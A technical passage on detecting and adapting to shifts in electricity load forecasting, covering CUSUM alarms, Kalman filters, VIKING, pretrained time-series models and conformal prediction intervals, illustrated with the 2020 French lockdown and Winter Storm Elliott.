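The French model's errors stayed well above normal from March 16 until at least June 7, 2020. An alarm after three days, or even two weeks, would have left most of that period to correct the forecasts. News reports gave an earlier warning in this case, but a CUSUM would also detect an unannounced change.

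In a storm, the same rule is too slow. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's peak forecasts were 6.6% too low on December 23, 2022 and 7.2% too low on December 24. Its average error at the daily peak in December 2025 was 1.57%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2%, so the two misses were 3.3 and 3.6 standard deviations. The CUSUM for low forecasts would have reached 2.8 after the first day and 5.9 after the second, triggering the alarm on December 24, after both peaks had passed. A rule that reacted to a single large error would have triggered on December 23, but by the time PJM knew that day's load, it had already issued the day-ahead forecast for December 24.

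Hourly errors are available sooner. By mid-morning on December 23, an operator could have seen load running above the forecast and started the plants that can respond quickly. To start slower plants, the operator would have needed a warning a day or more earlier, which only the weather forecast could have provided.

During Uri, blackouts held the metered load far below the forecast, so a CUSUM of the forecast errors would have wrongly signalled that the forecasts were too high.

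## Can a model adapt to the shift by itself?

After an alarm, the forecast still needs correcting. EDF's experts did this by hand in March 2020, but a model can also correct itself using each new day's metered load. Obst and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on data from the French lockdown. The best one reduced the average error in the first month from 4.83% to 2.54%, but people had to give it the date the lockdown began.

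### Giving recent days more weight

EDF's generalized additive model (GAM) has too many coefficients to estimate again from a few days of lockdown data. For their first methods, Obst and colleagues therefore froze its curves and gave each effect a multiplier. If $f(x_t)$ is the list of the model's effects on day $t$, in standardised form, and $\theta_t$ is the list of multipliers, the forecast is

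$$
\hat y_t=\theta_t^{\top}f(x_t).
$$

This leaves only ten numbers to adapt. A multiplier can shrink the whole effect of temperature, for example, but can't change the shape of its curve.

The simplest method re-estimates the multipliers every day by least squares and weights a day that is $t-s$ days old by $e^{-\mu(t-s)}$. With $\mu=0.05$, the weight halves about every two weeks. Obst and colleagues used the $\mu$ that worked best in the last year of the training data, and the error in the first month of lockdown was 3.94%. That year had nothing like a lockdown, so this $\mu$ was probably too small for March 2020.

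### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter adapts the same multipliers, but it also calculates how uncertain each one is and changes the uncertain ones most. It assumes that

$$
y_t=\theta_t^{\top}f(x_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t .
$$

The first equation says that the load is the sum of the rescaled effects plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the second, the true multipliers drift by a random step each day, and the covariance matrix $Q$ sets the size of the steps. Once the day's load is known, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the forecast error:

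$$
\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+K_t\,\big(y_t-\hat\theta_t^{\top}f(x_t)\big),\qquad
K_t=\frac{1}{v_t}\,P_t f(x_t).
$$

$P_t$ is the uncertainty about the multipliers, $v_t=\sigma^2+f(x_t)^{\top}P_t f(x_t)$ is the variance of the forecast error, and $K_t$ is called the gain. Each observation reduces the uncertainty, and each day's drift adds some back:

$$
P_{t+1}=P_t-K_t f(x_t)^{\top}P_t+Q.
$$

$Q$ determines how fast the filter adapts. If $Q$ is zero, the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, until a new day hardly changes the multipliers. This "static" filter had an error of 4.81%, almost the same as the unadapted model's. For the "dynamic" filter, Obst and colleagues searched for the $Q$ that best explained the training data, and the error fell to 3.66%. They then made $Q$ very large on a single date, the start of the lockdown, which made all the multipliers uncertain again and reduced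 the dynamic filter's error to 2.73%.

A filter with one multiplier shows why the break helps so much. Let $f(x_t)$ always be 1, so that $\theta$ is simply the level of load in GW, and set $\sigma^2=1$ and $Q=0.01$. After a long calm period, the gain settles at 9.5%. Then load falls from 60 to 50 GW and stays there. If $Q$ is 1 at the start of the lockdown, the gain jumps to 52% and then declines over the following days. Without noise, the forecasts are too high by these amounts:

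| Day of lockdown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10.0 GW | 9.0 GW | 8.2 GW | 7.4 GW | 6.7 GW |
| Break on day 1 | 10.0 GW | 4.8 GW | 3.1 GW | 2.3 GW | 1.8 GW |

The break does nothing for the first day's forecast, because the filter has no lockdown data yet.

### Fine-tuning and the week's lead from Italy

Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, including the curves. It starts from the trained coefficients $\beta$ and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the squared error $\mathcal L$ on the lockdown days so far:

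$$
\beta\leftarrow\beta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L(\beta).
$$

Obst and colleagues took between 50 and 100 steps of size $\alpha$. Stopping early keeps the coefficients close to their old values, which matters when there are only a few days of data. Only the weights on past load changed noticeably, so the temperature curves stayed almost the same. The error was 2.78%.

Because Italy locked down earlier, Obst and colleagues could adapt the French model before any French lockdown data existed. They fitted a similar model to Italian load, fine-tuned it on data from February 28 onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They then scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian load and added them to the French coefficients. On March 16 and 17, the resulting model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 MW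 for the unadapted model.

The advantage didn't last. The Italian version's error was 4.11% over the first month and 6.09% from April 16 to June 7, when it was about twice that of the unadapted model. Italian load had recovered faster than French load. Fine-tuning the model on French data as well reduced the error to 2.81% in the first month and 1.72% in the second period.

### Why a bad forecast improved the combination

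The last method combines all these forecasts in a weighted average. Its weighting rule, ML-Poly, gives more weight to forecasts that would have improved the combination in the past. Obst and colleagues had 11 candidates and added the forecast that treats every day as a Saturday, although its first-month error of 6.09% was the worst of all. Adding it reduced the combination's error from 3.01%, which was worse than the best single method, to 2.54%.

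The Saturday forecast helped because it was wrong in the opposite direction. In the invented lockdown grid from the section on 2020, true load was 50 GW, the ordinary Wednesday forecast was 52 GW and the Saturday formula gave 44 GW. An average with three quarters of the weight on the Wednesday forecast and one quarter on the Saturday forecast is 50 GW. A more accurate second forecast of 51 GW would have helped less, since no average of 51 and 52 is below 51. In France, nearly all the other forecasts were too high at the start.

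In the second period, once the other methods had adapted, the combination did slightly better without the Saturday forecast. Obst and colleagues had added that forecast after seeing that lockdown load curves looked like Saturday ones, so the 2.54% figure benefits from some hindsight.

| Method | Before lockdown | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 | Uses the lockdown date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
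| Unadapted GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% | No |
| GAM corrected by its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% | No |
| More weight on recent days | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% | No |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% | No |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% | No |
| Static filter with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% | Yes |
| Dynamic filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% | Yes |
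| Change transferred from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% | Yes |
| Italian change, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% | Yes |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% | Yes |
| Combination without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% | Yes |
| Combination with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% | Yes |

### People supplied the date

Among methods that didn't use the lockdown date, the lowest first-month error was 3.66%, which was 1.17 percentage points below the original 4.83%. Methods that used the date reduced the error by up to another 1.12 points. Fine-tuning used the date to select which days to learn from, and the combination used it to set when to bring in the new forecasts. So about half of the largest reduction depended on people noticing that something had happened and telling the software when.

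A detector might have supplied the date instead. A CUSUM on the French errors would probably have raised an alarm by March 18 or 19. If the filter had run at the unadapted model's error for three days before the break, the month's average would have risen from 2.73% to only about 2.9%. This is a rough estimate, and Obst and colleagues did not test an automatic break. False alarms would also have been a problem, because a gain of 52% on an ordinary day makes the next forecast follow noise.

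*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes VIKING, a method that doesn't need a date. It treats the variances $\sigma^2$ and $Q$ as unknowns that drift over time. When the multipliers seem to be changing faster, judging by the errors, VIKING raises its estimate of $Q$ and the filter adapts faster. People still have to choose how quickly the variances can change.

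### A competition ten months later

The two researchers, who had also worked on the French study, used an early version of VIKING to win a competition to forecast electricity demand during the pandemic. The organisers, Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, describe it in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022). The data came from an undisclosed city with an average load of 1.1 GW. Teams forecast the load for each hour of the next day using load data up to 8 a.m., and received another day of data after each submission. The test covered the 30 days from January 18 to February 16, 2021.

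Of the 37 teams that entered the test phase, 20 finished. Only nine clearly beat a benchmark that copied the load from the most recent day of the same type. The top five teams had errors 20–30% below the benchmark's, and the winners' average error was 10.84 MW, or about 1% of average load. All the leading teams used recent load to update or retrain their models.

They also compared versions of four models, trained on data from before 2020. The figures are average errors in MW over the 30 test days:

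| Model | Not adapted | Dynamic filter | Dynamic filter with break | Faster filter, set using 2020 data | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only | 14.6 | 14.4 | 16.2 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Linear | 22.8 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| GAM | 22.7 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Small neural network | 16.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

VIKING beat the filter with a hand-set break for three of the four models and nearly matched it for the fourth. This is encouraging because it shows that a filter can follow an unsettled period without being given the date of the break. But the test began ten months after the break, so it doesn't show that VIKING would have reacted quickly enough in the first weeks of March 2020. The version in the table also includes improvements made after the competition.

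Even the "not adapted" column includes a correction based on the previous day's errors, which is a form of adaptation. Some of the winners' success also came from improving the temperature forecasts rather than from modeling demand. They noticed that the forecasts supplied to every team were poor, and a statistical correction cut the average temperature error for 2020 from 3.0°C to 1.7°C.

Human judgement was less useful here than in France. During the 30 days, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method. At one point they mixed in a simple benchmark, and on February 8 they relied on a single model because it had done best the week before. If they had kept their first combination, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. They write, "We should have trusted the aggregation's robustness." In France, people had contributed a fact missing from the data, whereas these changes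 were guesses based on a few days of results.

Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the teams trained on many months of pandemic data, so their methods might not cope with a different shock. They also point out that every model in a large combination needs staff and computing time.

### Networks that kept learning in Melbourne

In their Melbourne study, Prabowo and colleagues tested adaptation from the first day of a lockdown, using online networks that took one gradient step for every new hourly reading. At the building complex where the frozen network's error had risen about tenfold, the same type of network updated online had an error of about 21 kWh per hour during the first lockdown, roughly twice its earlier error. FSNet, a network designed to learn quickly without losing what it learned earlier, had an error of 13.6 kWh per hour with only load and calendar data, and 11.8 with pedestrian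 counts added. FSNet was the best method at 12 of the 13 complexes.

Online learning did not always help. At the same complex, a linear model that used only load and calendar data had an error of 89.6 with or without updates. Prabowo and colleagues chose the learning rate using a single month before the lockdown. A stable month can easily favour a rate close to zero, which is the same problem as tuning a filter on calm years.

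Prabowo and colleagues also limited every model's forecasts to the range between the lowest and highest load of the period being forecast, such as the first lockdown. An operator could not have known that range in advance, so the limit probably made the worst forecasts look better than they were.

### Pretrained time-series models

Since about 2024, several companies have released forecasting models trained on large collections of time series from many fields. These models can forecast a new series "zero-shot", from its recent history alone. Their coefficients stay fixed, but the history can cover months, so in principle they can adapt to a new pattern without retraining.

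*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) tested four pretrained models on Texas load in three periods, one of which was March and April 2020. Each score is the forecast error divided by the typical week-to-week change in load. With twelve weeks of history, the three best pretrained models scored 0.31 to 0.33 for day-ahead forecasts, while a conventional statistical model scored 0.37 and repeating last week's load scored 0.75. These scores average all three periods, with only seven forecasts from each, so they are weak evidence about lockdowns.

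*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tested how errors in weather forecasts affect Amazon's Chronos-2 and networks trained only on local data. Given exact next-day values for California's temperature, wind output and solar output, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 had an error of 2.13%, and TimesNet, the best local network, had 2.40%. With the highest level of random noise added to those inputs, the error rose to 3.75% for the fine-tuned Chronos-2 and 3.72% for TimesNet, and was 5.65% for Chronos-2 without fine-tuning. The noise was independent from hour to hour, whereas a weather service that misses a cold front is wrong in the same direction all day. Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

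Other results are less favourable. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found zero-shot errors from 7.7% to over 14% across solar, wind and load forecasts, and judged them far too high for running a grid. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) used two years of daily consumption data from one home. A network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28, slightly better than the 4.49 of a fine-tuned model with over 500 million.

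*TS-Fault* (2026) introduced artificial faults into time series and tested 21 models. The three pretrained models were among the most accurate on clean data, but the faults increased their errors more than those of any other model. The paper suggests that these models are strongly biased toward regular cycles and have no way to adjust when the cycles change. A lockdown changes the weekly cycle of electricity demand in a similar way, though artificial faults can be far more severe.

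Tests on past events may also overstate how well these models perform. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks appear word for word in public pretraining data, and *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that good results are therefore hard to distinguish from recall. Even a model that was never trained on Texas load may have been trained on other series that include the 2020 lockdown, an advantage no forecaster had in March 2020. Zhao and colleagues propose creating artificial events of known size and duration at test time, so that no model can have been trained on them.

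### Learning from a passing event

A model that adapts quickly will also adapt to temporary changes. In the one-multiplier example, suppose load drops by 10 GW for a single day and then returns to normal. The next forecast is about 1 GW too low with a gain of 9.5%, and more than 5 GW too low with a gain of 52%. Forecasts that are too low usually cost more than forecasts that are too high.

The Italian transfer made a slower version of this mistake when Italian demand recovered. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that pretrained models forecasting economic data overshot just after a shock subsided and took time to return to their usual accuracy.

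One reply is that a model that keeps adapting will also correct its mistakes. The French combination gave the Italian version less weight as that version's forecasts got worse, and the combination's error continued to fall. For isolated events, forecasters can intervene. February 5 had been an unusual day in each of the three previous years, so de Vilmarest and Goude lowered their forecast for it. A week later, they adjusted the recorded load for that day so it wouldn't distort the forecast for February 12. This worked because they recognised the event from past years, but nobody knew in March 2020 how long the lockdown would last.

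### Forgetting the old pattern before it returns

New training can erase what a model learned before, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a day's weight in training halves every two weeks, a day from 24 weeks ago counts for about 1/4,000 as much as today. After a summer of this training, winter data would have very little influence on the model's forecasts.

Freezing the curves, as Obst and colleagues did for the Kalman filter, is a partial remedy. The model keeps the shape of its response to cold and adapts only the multipliers. Its errors were lower during the reopening than in the first month, so those twelve weeks show no sign of damage. FSNet is another remedy, but the Melbourne results are weak evidence for it. It was already more accurate than the other networks before the lockdown, so its lead afterwards may not be due to better memory.

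Frozen curves can still produce wrong forecasts when the weather changes. On the toy grid, heating adds 5 GW at 10°C, and the lockdown removes 5 GW. If every lockdown day so far has been 10°C, a filter can match the load by lowering the base from 50 to 45 GW or by setting the heating multiplier to zero. Both versions fit the recent data equally well. At −5°C, the first forecasts 65 GW, which is correct, and the second forecasts 50 GW. Small recent errors therefore don't guarantee that an adapted model will forecast accurately in a cold snap.

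### Hiding the change

Adaptation can also keep errors too small to set off an alarm. In the CUSUM example, a lasting shift of one standard deviation took about ten days to detect. But a filter with a gain of 9.5% removes that fraction of the remaining error each day. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM then peaks at 1.8, below the threshold of 5, and falls back to zero. The forecasts are fine, but nobody learns that demand has changed, which people planning next winter's supply may need to know.

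Operators can avoid this by running a frozen copy of the model next to the adaptive one and monitoring the copy's errors. They can also monitor the adaptation. In France, the drop in the weight given to the previous day's load on Mondays would have been a clue that the working week had changed. Monitoring the adaptation is easier with a GAM, whose coefficients correspond to named effects, than with a neural network.

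## Do uncertainty estimates widen when they should?

After a shift, a model's forecasts stay wrong until it adapts, and an operator who receives only the forecast can't tell how wrong it might be. A prediction interval can help if it widens at the right time. On the toy grid, the interval stayed at 2 GW either side of the forecast and missed the true load in both the lockdown and the extreme cold. Forecasters can make an interval respond to unusual inputs, which helps before a storm, or to recent errors, which helps a few days into a lockdown.

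### Single numbers in 2020 and 2022

After Winter Storm Elliott, operators quoted their day-ahead forecasts as single numbers. For December 23, 2022, PJM had forecast a peak of 127,000 MW and MISO 100,033 MW, and S&P Global gives no range for either. The published forecasts that Ruan and colleagues checked for 2020 were also single numbers. Operators may have had ranges internally, but a single number like 127,000 MW doesn't show whether the likely error is 1% or 10%.

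Great Britain sizes its electricity reserves to be sufficient in all but four hours a year, which requires estimating very rare forecast errors (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023, *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*). Global forecasting competitions required probabilistic forecasts in 2014 and 2017, but the pandemic competition that Farrokhabadi and colleagues organised in 2021 required only single numbers rather than ranges, and ranked teams by average error.

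Some operators now forecast their own errors. Since at least April 2025, ERCOT has rated the possible error two days ahead as low, medium or high. For September 10, 2026, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) gave load a low rating, meaning a possible under-forecast of less than 1,500 MW. A high rating covers any possible under-forecast above 3,000 MW. On December 22, 2022, load exceeded the forecast by 5,883 MW, almost twice the threshold for a high rating.

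ERCOT has also worked on a full range for each of the next 168 hours. Khan's *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments* describes a method that uses past forecast errors from within 30 days of the same date in the previous three years. That gives about 180 days, so the 99th percentile depends on the worst one or two days, and a storm that comes once a decade will usually be missing from the sample. The Southwest Power Pool also evaluates possible errors for the next seven days, at confidence levels up to 99.5%, according to Baskin's *SPP Uncertainty Forecast*.

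PJM has trained a machine-learning model that uses the load forecast and the weather to predict the next day's total error, which includes errors in load, wind and solar forecasts and unexpected plant outages. In an example from PJM's *Operation Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), load was 9,794 MW above the forecast between 5 and 6 p.m. on January 16, 2022, and outages removed another 5,383 MW. Since the model's inputs are mostly weather and forecasts, the error it predicts can rise before a cold snap but not at the start of a lockdown.

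*Proposed Error Percentiles for Day Ahead Scheduling Reserve Quantities* (O'Neill, 2025) puts the 95th percentile of PJM's load under-forecasts at 3.55%, or 4.5 GW on a forecast of 127 GW. On December 23, 2022, PJM's load was 9 GW above the forecast.

### Why the usual interval stays narrow

The simplest prediction interval comes from past errors. If 90% of them were smaller than 2 GW, the 90% interval runs from 2 GW below the new forecast to 2 GW above it. After a shift, the forecasts get worse but the interval keeps its old width.

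During the March 2020 lockdown, the unadapted French model's errors shifted by nearly three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the forecast, so a shift of exactly three would leave it containing about 9% of outcomes instead of 90%.

Recalculating the interval every day from the past two years of errors would hardly help. After a month, only 30 of the 730 errors would come from the lockdown, so the interval would extend 1.84 standard deviations and coverage would be about 12%.

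Simulated and real data show the same problem in milder forms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) simulated a series whose average suddenly changed, and the coverage of 90% intervals based on older errors fell to about 84%. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tested a LightGBM model on a small data-centre load that had risen in mid-May, about 61% of the way through the training period. The model's 90% intervals contained only 82.4%, 73.9% and 63.4% of outcomes in three forecasting tasks.

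### What the Kalman filter's variance depends on

A Kalman filter, which adapts a model's multipliers every day, also produces a variance for each forecast. In the version that Obst and colleagues used for France, it is

$$
\operatorname{Var}(y_t\mid\text{past})=\sigma^2+f(x_t)^{\top}P_t f(x_t).
$$

The first term is ordinary noise and the second is uncertainty about the multipliers. The model updates that uncertainty daily using $P_{t+1}=P_t-K_t f(x_t)^{\top}P_t+Q$, where the gain $K_t$ depends only on $P_t$, the inputs and $\sigma^2$.

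The load $y_t$ does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. With $\sigma^2$ and $Q$ fixed, the variance depends on the inputs and on how many days of data the filter has had, but not on how wrong its forecasts were. Two filters given the same inputs will compute the same variance, even if one has forecast perfectly and the other has been 10 GW too high every day.

The one-multiplier filter from the previous section had $\sigma^2=1$ and $Q=0.01$, and load fell by 10 GW on the first day of a lockdown. These are its errors and its 90% intervals:

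| Day of lockdown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no break | 10.0 GW | 9.0 GW | 8.2 GW | 7.4 GW | 6.7 GW |
| Interval, no break | ±1.7 GW | ±1.7 GW | ±1.7 GW | ±1.7 GW | ±1.7 GW |
| Error, break on day 1 | 10.0 GW | 4.8 GW | 3.1 GW | 2.3 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Interval, break on day 1 | ±2.4 GW | ±2.0 GW | ±1.9 GW | ±1.9 GW | ±1.8 GW |

The interval widens at the break only because a person raised $Q$ for that day. Even then, it first contains the true load on day 5, mainly because the forecast has improved by that point.

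Unusual inputs do widen the interval. If $f(x_t)$ were 5 instead of 1, as it might be for a heating effect in extreme cold, the variance would be $1+25\times0.105=3.6$ and the interval about ±3.1 GW. But the added width reflects only uncertainty about the multiplier, because the filter treats the frozen temperature curve as correct, even at temperatures below the coldest training day.

VIKING, which also learns the variances, can in principle respond to errors. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French load with a version in which only $Q$ could change, and its stated standard deviation varied little over time. Disagreement between weather forecasts was a more useful signal. They ran the load model on three weather forecasts and used the spread of the results to help predict the variance.

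They judged the intervals by the quantile loss, which penalizes placing a percentile too high or too low. Compared with a filter that used a single weather forecast, combining three forecasts and letting the variance depend on weather and calendar reduced the loss at the 1st and 99th percentiles by 18% and 11%. Adding the spread among the three forecasts increased the reductions to 21% and 17%. The spread should help when the path of a storm is uncertain. In a lockdown, the weather forecasts would be as close together as usual, so the spread would not widen the intervals. The forecasts could also all predict the same record low temperature, which would leave the spread small just when the load model was extrapolating.

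### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction is a more careful way to build intervals from past errors, and it comes with a guarantee. The forecaster sets aside some past days that the model was not trained on, ranks the sizes of the errors on those days, and uses one of them as the interval's half-width. For 90% coverage with $n$ errors, it is the one with rank

$$
k=\lceil (n+1)\times 0.9\rceil .
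$$

With 99 past errors, $k$ is 90. If the past errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, meaning any order is equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model has larger past errors and so gets a wider interval.

A lockdown breaks the assumption, since the new errors are much larger than the old ones. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that the loss of coverage has an upper bound that depends on how much the old and new distributions differ. The bound is reassuring when drift is slow, but it guarantees very little in a lockdown because the two distributions barely overlap.

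For covariate shift, forecasters can restore the guarantee by weighting past days by how much they resemble tomorrow, as the WATCH detector does. They need to know how much more common days like tomorrow have become, and the relation between inputs and load must not have changed. Weighting can't help with the toy grid's −10°C day, because no past days resemble it.

### Changing the level after every miss

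Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability and let the interval respond to its own misses. Let $\alpha$ be the intended share of misses, $a_t$ the level used on day $t$, and $g$ a step size. The interval on day $t$ is wide enough to have contained a share $1-a_t$ of past errors. Then

$$
a_{t+1}=a_t+g\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),
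$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the load fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which widens the next interval. A day without a miss raises the level slightly.

With $\alpha=0.10$ and $g=0.05$, a miss changes the level by $0.05\times(0.10-1)=-0.045$. Suppose the toy grid's past errors are normally distributed, with a 90% interval of ±2 GW, and a lockdown then makes every forecast 5 GW too high. For simplicity, we don't add the new errors to the past ones.

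| Day | Level | Interval | Contains the true load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | ±2.0 GW | No |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±2.3 GW | No |
| 3 | 0.01 | ±3.1 GW | No |
| 4 | −0.035 | infinite | Yes |

When the level is below zero, the interval has to contain more than 100% of past errors, so it becomes infinite. Each day without a miss then raises the level by 0.005, so the interval stays infinite for seven days. An infinite interval is a clear warning that past errors are no longer a guide, but it doesn't help an operator decide how many plants to start. In practice the response would also be a day slower, because a day-ahead forecaster has to issue tomorrow's forecast before today's full load is known.

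Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. At that size, the interval becomes infinite after 23 misses in a row.

Their guarantee holds for any sequence of data. An infinite interval can't miss, so the level can never fall more than one step below zero, and this limits how many misses can accumulate. Over $T$ forecasts,

$$
\left|\text{share of misses}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+g}{T g}.
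$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $19/T$, so after a year of daily forecasts the share of misses must be between 4.8% and 15.2%. With a step of 0.005, the right-hand side is $181/T$, and it would take almost ten years of daily forecasts to guarantee the same precision.

A forecaster can avoid infinite intervals by adjusting the width directly. Suppose the toy grid's forecaster adds 0.9 GW to the half-width after a miss and subtracts 0.1 GW otherwise. In the same lockdown, the interval grows from ±2.0 GW to ±5.6 GW and contains the true load on day 5. The two adjustments again balance to give 90% coverage in the long run, but the forecaster has to choose a suitable step in gigawatts.

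De Vilmarest and colleagues (2023) used a related method that raises each percentile when the load was above it and lowers it otherwise. They tested it on electricity demand in seven US cities, and on demand minus local wind and solar output in 14 British regions. Their score combines forecast accuracy with the quality of the range, and lower is better.

| Method | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US cities 2020 | US cities 2021 |
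|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adapted | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Kalman filter with its own variance | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Kalman filter, fixed percentiles | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Kalman filter, adaptive percentiles | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Most of the improvement during the pandemic came from correcting the forecast itself. In the US cities, also adapting the percentiles reduced the score by about another 23%, compared with using the filter's own variance. The results depended heavily on the step size. When only the percentiles adapted, one badly chosen step size gave a score of 1.75 for 2021, over three times the score without adaptation. The researchers ran nine step sizes and combined the results, so they didn't have to choose one.

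### Coverage and width on electricity data

Conformal intervals come close to their target coverage in long tests on ordinary data. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, built 90% intervals around New York's published day-ahead forecasts. They fixed the design using data up to 2013 and applied it to 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026. Calibrated on two years of errors, the intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes and had an average width of 5.8% of the forecast, or about 1,000 MW.

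Annual coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. The 2016 figure means two-thirds more misses than intended, which can happen by chance because load forecast errors come in streaks.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, estimated how large such swings can be in New England. They used the errors of 2024 to set an interval of ±549 MW and kept it for 2025, when it contained 91.2% of outcomes. If the errors had been exchangeable, the year's coverage would almost certainly have been between 89.1% and 90.9%. Allowing for streaks, they put the plausible range at 84.4% to 93.5%, so an operator who finds 85% coverage over a year can't conclude that the method is faulty.

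Adaptive corrections help most where the original intervals are too narrow. For the data-centre load, an online correction raised LightGBM's coverage to between 87.3% and 87.9% in all three tasks. A neural network that already had wide intervals gained less than one percentage point of coverage from the same correction, even though its 24-hour intervals widened from 10.9 to 12.6 kW.

Results for electricity prices are similar. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study of European markets in which using recent misses to adjust prediction intervals raised their coverage from about 74% to the intended 80% during a distribution shift.

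*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared several adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hours, or about six weeks, of electricity demand in New South Wales. The data come from ELEC2, whose price labels are a poor test of drift detection. The paper gives the widths of prediction intervals in the dataset's scaled units.

| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width |
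|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal, self-tuning step | 93.9% | 6 | infinite | 0.530 |
| Direct control of the width | 95.0% | 1 | 0.528 | 0.524 |
| The same, with memory of past misses | 95.0% | 2 | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| Universal portfolio | 93.3% | 3 | 0.507 | 0.487 |

The infinite average in the first row shows that the problem in the worked example also occurs on real demand data. A single infinite interval is enough to make the average infinite, but the problem is not visible in the median.

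Differences between the better methods can be small. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) tested a new combination of methods on electricity demand in Ordos, China. Coverage stayed near 90%, and the intervals were 1.7% to 3.3% narrower than those of an existing control method. These tests don't isolate a lockdown or a severe storm, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform during either.

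### Every miss in the same storm

Average coverage doesn't depend on when the misses happen. A 90% interval can miss on 36 days a year and still meet its target. The worst days of Uri, Elliott and Fern total fewer than 36, so an interval could miss on all of them, contain the load on every mild day, and still exceed its coverage target. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive method's guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction.

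Adaptive intervals are particularly likely to widen too late in short events. PJM's usual errors at the daily peak imply a 90% interval of about 3.3% either side of the forecast. Its forecasts for the two days of Winter Storm Elliott were too low by at least twice that. PJM issued the second forecast before it knew the first day's peak, so an adaptive interval would have had the same width on both days, missed both peaks, and been widest after the storm.

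*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) calculated prediction intervals for the severity of weather-related power outages. The intervals contained 86.1% of outcomes overall, but only 58.4% for floods and 47.6% for tropical cyclones, which caused some of the largest outages in the test year. Calibrating each type of event separately raised coverage for cyclones to 79.2% and made the intervals 11% wider on average. However, the event types came from storm reports compiled afterwards, so a utility could not have used this correction in advance.

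Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that judging load forecasts by their mean percentage error was "wholly inappropriate" and that the question should be "how big are we missing?" Her objection also applies to coverage, which averages over all days and ignores the size of a miss. A load 0.1 GW outside the interval counts the same as one 5 GW outside.

The Winkler score accounts for the size of a miss. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the load falls outside the interval. On the toy grid, an ordinary day scores 4, the width of the interval in gigawatts. A day with a 5 GW error, which puts the load 3 GW outside the interval, scores $4+20\times3=64$. But averaging hides these misses as well, since two such days in a year of otherwise ordinary ones raise the average only from 4 to 4.3.

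In the French weather study, de Vilmarest and colleagues found that letting the variance depend on weather and calendar improved their overall score by only 1.2%, from 285 to 281 MW, but improved the quantile loss by 14% at the 1st percentile and 11% at the 99th. A forecaster who looked only at the overall score might have dismissed the change as too small to matter.

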